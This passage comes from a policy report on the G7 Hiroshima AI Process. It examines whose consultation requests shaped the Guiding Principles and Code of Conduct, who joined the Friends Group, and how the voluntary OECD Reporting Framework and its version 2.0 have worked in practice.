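Civil society organisations got much less of what they asked for. Shrishak asked the G7 to turn the introduction's ban on harmful systems into a separate principle, but the G7 left it in the introduction and softened it. He also wanted companies to withdraw systems whose risks they could not control and to report near misses, but the final text includes neither request. Davies's *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, written for the campaign group Connected by Data, asked for a principle on involving the communities that AI affects and for mandatory public disclosure of incidents. It also asked for a commitment to share information instead of a promise to "work towards" it, but the final text kept "work towards". These are only a handful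 of responses, and the Commission may have received others that asked for different changes.

Several of the more demanding requests from Kyoto also have no counterpart in what the G7 adopted. The seven kinds of risk in the Code do not include the widening gap between rich and poor countries, which Mazza wanted the G7 to treat as a risk. The Code does not cover connectivity or the gender gap, both of which Bogdan-Martin had raised. She also wanted technical standards to be a prerequisite, but the G7 still asks for their adoption only "where appropriate". Ressa's criticism of companies that profit from surveillance had no effect on the text either. Murai had proposed combining self-assessment with monitoring by an independent third party. In the Code, the G7 encourages companies to assess themselves but does not require an independent check that they follow it. EY had also asked for independent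 checks in high-risk cases and for a definition of "audit", but the G7 removed the word from the principles.

Other requests made in Kyoto do match what the G7 adopted, but most of these matches have a simpler explanation. Cerf called for developers to disclose the sources of their training material, but a similar sentence on transparency of training datasets was already in the draft. Clegg wanted common ways to identify AI-made images, and the Code encourages work on shared standards for this, but SIIA had asked for much the same in writing. Wong wanted developers to say how they test their models. The Code's instructions on publishing evaluation results fit that request well and add detail that was not in the draft principles. They also follow from the September promise of public reporting, so the drafters might have written them anyway.

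The most likely sign of Kyoto's influence is outside the principles and the Code, in the accompanying *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). In it, the leaders hope that AI will benefit developing economies "with a view to closing digital divides and achieving digital inclusion". The ministers had mentioned developing economies in September but not digital divides, and Mazza and Bogdan-Martin had both pressed the point between then and the leaders' statement. But the phrase is common in diplomacy, and an official could have added it without the panel's help. The leaders also did not ask developers, in the principles or the Code, to help connect people who are still offline.

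### The December framework and the leaders' meeting

The Cabinet Office's plan for the year had suggested that opinions from Kyoto would mainly feed into the later principles for all AI actors. The leaders told ministers to finish these principles by the end of the year and to consult people inside and outside the G7, including in developing countries. The ministers approved them on 1 December, which left a month for a worldwide consultation. In their statement, the ministers thank "numerous stakeholders around the globe" for taking part but do not link any comment to any clause.

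The framework they approved combines the OECD's summer report, the principles, the Code and a set of joint projects. The new text is short. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* repeats the eleven headings word for word and says that everyone who develops, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI should apply them "when and as relevant and appropriate". A hospital that buys an AI system would have to work out for itself which of the eleven apply. The ministers had said in September that they would develop principles for deployment and use, so a reader might have expected something more specific. The October principles, and the draft before them, had already said that they applied to all AI actors.

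The ministers added a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use. In it, they ask people and organisations to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, including their understanding of how AI can worsen problems such as disinformation. The ministers also encourage sharing information about new risks. The principle partly resembles Bogdan-Martin's suggestion about skills training, but the consultation draft already included a request for developers to support digital literacy.

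The other addition was an acknowledgement that different actors have different responsibilities, and that only developers can carry out some of the principles. Wong had argued in Kyoto for dividing up responsibilities, and SIIA and EY asked for similar clarity in writing. So did BSA's *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023), which the software industry group sent on 9 November, after adoption. Because several parties asked for the same thing, the change can't be credited to any one of them. The ministers also didn't say who should do what, which was the harder part of Wong's proposal. BSA's request to delete the eleventh principle failed, and since none of the headings changed, comments that arrived after 30 October could have affected only the introduction or the twelfth principle.

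The online summit that Kishida had announced in Kyoto took place five weeks after the leaders had approved the texts for developers. Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023), a Yomiuri Shimbun report from 19 October, still said the governments were expected to seek official agreement at the summit. The leaders instead approved the texts in writing. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) records that they "issued" a statement on 30 October and mentions no meeting. They may have wanted something ready for the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. Kishida promoted the Hiroshima AI Process there on the second day, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島ＡＩプロセスに関するＧ７首脳声明」の発出* (2023).

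The leaders met by video on 6 December, at 11:30 p.m. Japanese time, for about an hour and a half. AI was one of several subjects, after Ukraine and the Middle East, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023). Kishida, who chaired the meeting, welcomed the framework as the first in the world to set out comprehensively "the rules to be followed by the relevant actors". He still called them rules and said he now wanted to extend them to the Global South and the private sector.

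## Who joined after Kyoto and what they do

In Kyoto, Kishida had promised rules for the entire international community, including the Global South. He returned to that promise in Paris on 2 May 2024, at a side event of an OECD ministerial meeting, where he announced a Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group of 49 countries and regions (*Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, 2024). He didn't name any of them (Fortune, 2024). He now spoke of a "dark side of AI" as well as its benefits, but disinformation was again the only danger he named. His remedy was again technology that verifies who made a piece of content.

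Kishida said the group would work to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. The countries that joined were agreeing to rules other governments had already written.

### What membership means

Joining requires very little of a government. Japan's communications ministry, in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), calls the group a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, likewise says the country joined a voluntary set of principles. Neither government mentions any duty to pass a law, report on progress or make companies follow the Code.

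That probably helped the group grow. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and the European Union, and by March 2026 it had 66 members, about a third as many as the UN. Peru and Switzerland were among the newcomers, since both sent ministers to the group's March meeting but were not on the October list.

Most members are rich, though some large countries in the Global South have joined, most notably India. Under the World Bank's income groups at the time, 15 of the 57 countries on the October list were middle-income and none was low-income. The 15 were Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria, Serbia, Thailand, Türkiye and Viet Nam. All 27 EU countries had joined, compared with three in Africa.

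China and Russia were not on the list either. China's absence matters more, because its companies build some of the world's most capable AI systems, and the G7 wrote the Code for developers of such systems. Brazil had not joined either, but it attended the March 2026 meeting as the only observer.

Companies and international organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which Japan launched at the group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025. It had 16 founding members, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American civil society organisation that later joined the community. By March 2026 the community had 38 members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank.

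### A plan made of volunteers' projects

The second in-person meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Thirty-four of the 66 members took part, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, and nine countries, including Japan, sent ministers. The meeting ended with an Action Plan for the coming year, which collects projects that members and partners have offered to run.

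The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists projects under two headings, governing AI and using it. The governance projects include workshops, seminars and studies of how the G7 texts fit with other frameworks. For example, Singapore and Japan will compare the Code of Conduct with a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and Thailand will co-host a workshop where Southeast Asian participants can test an OECD toolkit for making AI policy. Under the second heading, the World Bank and Japan will run courses on skills, infrastructure, small AI systems and applications in local languages.

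In Kyoto, Brazil's Luciano Mazza de Andrade had asked for developers to adapt their models. The courses come closest to meeting that request, but they would train people from member countries instead.

Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt are the only governments that the plan lists as leading projects. Companies and other organisations lead most of the other projects. Several of these partners described what they were already doing. Autodesk, which makes design software, listed the AI principles and transparency cards it had already published, and Google mentioned the documentation it writes for its models.

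Japan also has a commercial interest in this outreach. The foreign ministry's *AI Diplomacy* describes working with like-minded and Global South countries on trustworthy AI while "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business". Kishida's keynote in Kyoto had combined the same two aims. In the week of the Tokyo meeting, the ministry hosted officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries. The officials visited Japanese companies to see how those companies use AI, according to the ministry's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026).

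### How companies report

In March 2024 the G7 governments asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor which companies follow the Code. Experts from business, academia and civil society in G7 countries helped with a draft questionnaire, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations from ten rich countries then tested it. Outsiders could therefore comment on a full draft, which they could not do with the Code itself, but developing countries again had no part in the drafting.

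The Reporting Framework opened in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations, is the most detailed independent study of it. An organisation answers 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how it finds and reduces risks, handles incidents and marks AI-made content. It can write as much or as little as it likes, about a single model or the whole company. The OECD publishes the answers and analyses them together, but nobody checks whether they are true.

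Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI systems could report if they were in an OECD or GPAI member country, or in another place that had formally adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, although those from Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus might have qualified through the European Union. Eight of the 13 were middle-income countries, more than half of the middle-income members on the October list.

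Under the rule, a Brazilian company could report because Brazil belongs to GPAI, even though Brazil had stayed out of the Friends Group. Companies in Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria could not, although their governments had joined the group. Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to every Friends Group country.

### Who reported, and what the OECD found

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025 and listed the organisations that submitted them in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta did not, though both it and Google had speakers on the Kyoto panel. The list also includes Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, so the number of reports overstates how many leading developers have described their practices.

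New reports then came slowly. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November 2025. Nine were from Japan, seven from the United States, and the rest from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. All eight are high-income countries. CAIDP counted 25 by 4 May 2026, only six more than a year earlier.

In September 2025 the OECD analysed 20 of the reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* It found that many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risks, including red-teaming and AI tools that help people understand how a model behaves, and that organisations often worked together on research and standards (OECD, 2025). These organisations volunteered to report on themselves, so the findings may be a poor guide to the many others that didn't.

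Some participants told the OECD that preparing a report had unexpectedly improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone reading the report. Participants also asked for clearer guidance.

### Can outsiders use the reports?

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the people who designed or used the framework. They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some organisations linked to other documents instead of answering. Those pages can change, so readers may later be unable to tell what an organisation originally reported.

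This was partly because many questions asked whether an organisation does something without asking how, so companies could answer that they had a privacy policy and reveal little about what was in it. Most companies also didn't separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described programmes for testing models but rarely gave error rates or other results, so a customer could learn that a company tests its models but not how well the models did.

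The argument for the looser format is that a stricter one would have kept some organizations out. The G7 wanted both three-person consultancies and companies that train large models to take part, and they can't sensibly answer identical questions. Companies may also prefer not to be compared. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

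Although the reporting format was flexible, fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted reports. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. They were a convenience sample recruited partly through professional networks, so awareness among the wider public is probably much lower.

The study's recommendations include mixing fixed and open questions, giving developers and deployers separate guidance, and having companies disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited. The researchers also suggested that governments and large customers count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts, which would give companies a commercial reason to take part without a legal duty. The study's criticisms are specific enough to be credible, although Brookings discloses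 that its donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have all filed reports, and that one co-author has since joined Amazon.

### A code without enforcement

The Code would remain voluntary even if the reports improved. In a June 2025 statement to the G7, CAIDP welcomed the Hiroshima AI Process as "critical progress" but said that voluntary commitments would not give enough legal clarity to protect human rights. It asked the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. The criticism carries some weight because CAIDP is part of the Partners' Community.

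Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, accept that the Code is soft law, guidance that nobody can enforce, but they still defend it. After comparing AI regulation across the G7, they conclude that the Code's principles fit well with each member's approach, even though the EU has a broad binding law and Japan has preferred guidelines. A company could therefore organise its work around one set of practices and adapt it to each country's rules. Yoichi Iida, who chaired the G7's working group, had described much the same goal in Kyoto.

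The argument is a good one for companies that already want to behave responsibly, because their costs fall. It doesn't help with companies that ignore the Code in countries without a binding law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa see a related gap and propose adding ways for people to seek redress when AI harms them. Shrishak had made a similar complaint about the draft principles.

Voluntary reporting can also lead to legal requirements. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI reporting today with climate reporting before 2017, when companies published figures in inconsistent formats. A common voluntary framework gave researchers comparable data and regulators a model to build on, and governments later made such reporting compulsory. The comparison supports defenders of the Hiroshima framework, because a shared voluntary format came first, but it also supports critics, because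 the clearest change in behaviour the paper cites followed a legal requirement. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the Reporting Framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler, has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. These changes address several complaints about the first version, especially those from small companies.

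The OECD did not announce any independent check on the answers. Saeri and colleagues still described the framework that autumn as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified", but they cited OECD publications from 2025, so they may have been describing the first version. They want reporting frameworks to ask companies which risks they face and what they are doing about each one, because companies can otherwise concentrate on familiar subjects. In their study of public documents from 200 large listed companies, 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against its makers' intentions or values. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was listed when the researchers chose the companies.

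More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0 by the launch, about twice as many as had reported under the first version. They include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and many smaller French companies, which fits a launch in Paris under France's G7 presidency. At least 14 of those listed had reported before. Google and Anthropic had also reported before but are not on the list, though they could still report again. Meta is not on the list and did not report under the first version either.

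Organisations that make a pledge are only promising to fill in a questionnaire. The OECD asked organisations to complete it by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next review, which should show how many of those that pledged have done it.

### Later forums and the UN

Japan kept using the Internet Governance Forum to promote this work. Its communications ministry ran a session on AI governance at the 2024 forum, and Iida was to lead another in 2025, after the Reporting Framework had opened. The Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025) gives the plan for that hour, which included time for the audience's opinions. The audience at the AI special session in Kyoto never got to give theirs. By 2025, though, people could comment only on how to carry out the Code. In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, one speaker presented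 the principles as something the G7 had adopted and other countries were free to take up.

The forum was one of several events used to promote the framework. In February 2026, the OECD and Japan hosted another with Microsoft and the Indian technology company Infosys at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Infosys was on the list of pledges three months later, a small sign that the outreach could bring in companies from outside the rich countries.

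Mazza said in Kyoto that the talks should in time move to bodies open to all countries. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up one such body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with a scientific panel on AI. The United Nations (2026) describes the Dialogue as a platform where all governments and other stakeholders can discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. That is nearly five times the number of Friends Group members that came to Tokyo. Gaps in access to AI were a recurring theme.

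This meets only part of his request. Brazil can now speak at the UN on the same terms as Japan or the United States, but governments did not negotiate common rules at the Dialogue, which produced a summary by its two chairs. The Hiroshima texts also remain with the G7 and the OECD. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* calls the first Dialogue a welcome beginning and recommends ways to make the next one more inclusive and effective.

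Brazil, meanwhile, was one of 29 countries that signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). China led the effort, and Russia also signed. So did at least three members of the Friends Group: Indonesia and Laos (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026) and Serbia (DW). Two other members, Brunei and Viet Nam, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University (2026). Supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process doesn't stop a government from backing another initiative.
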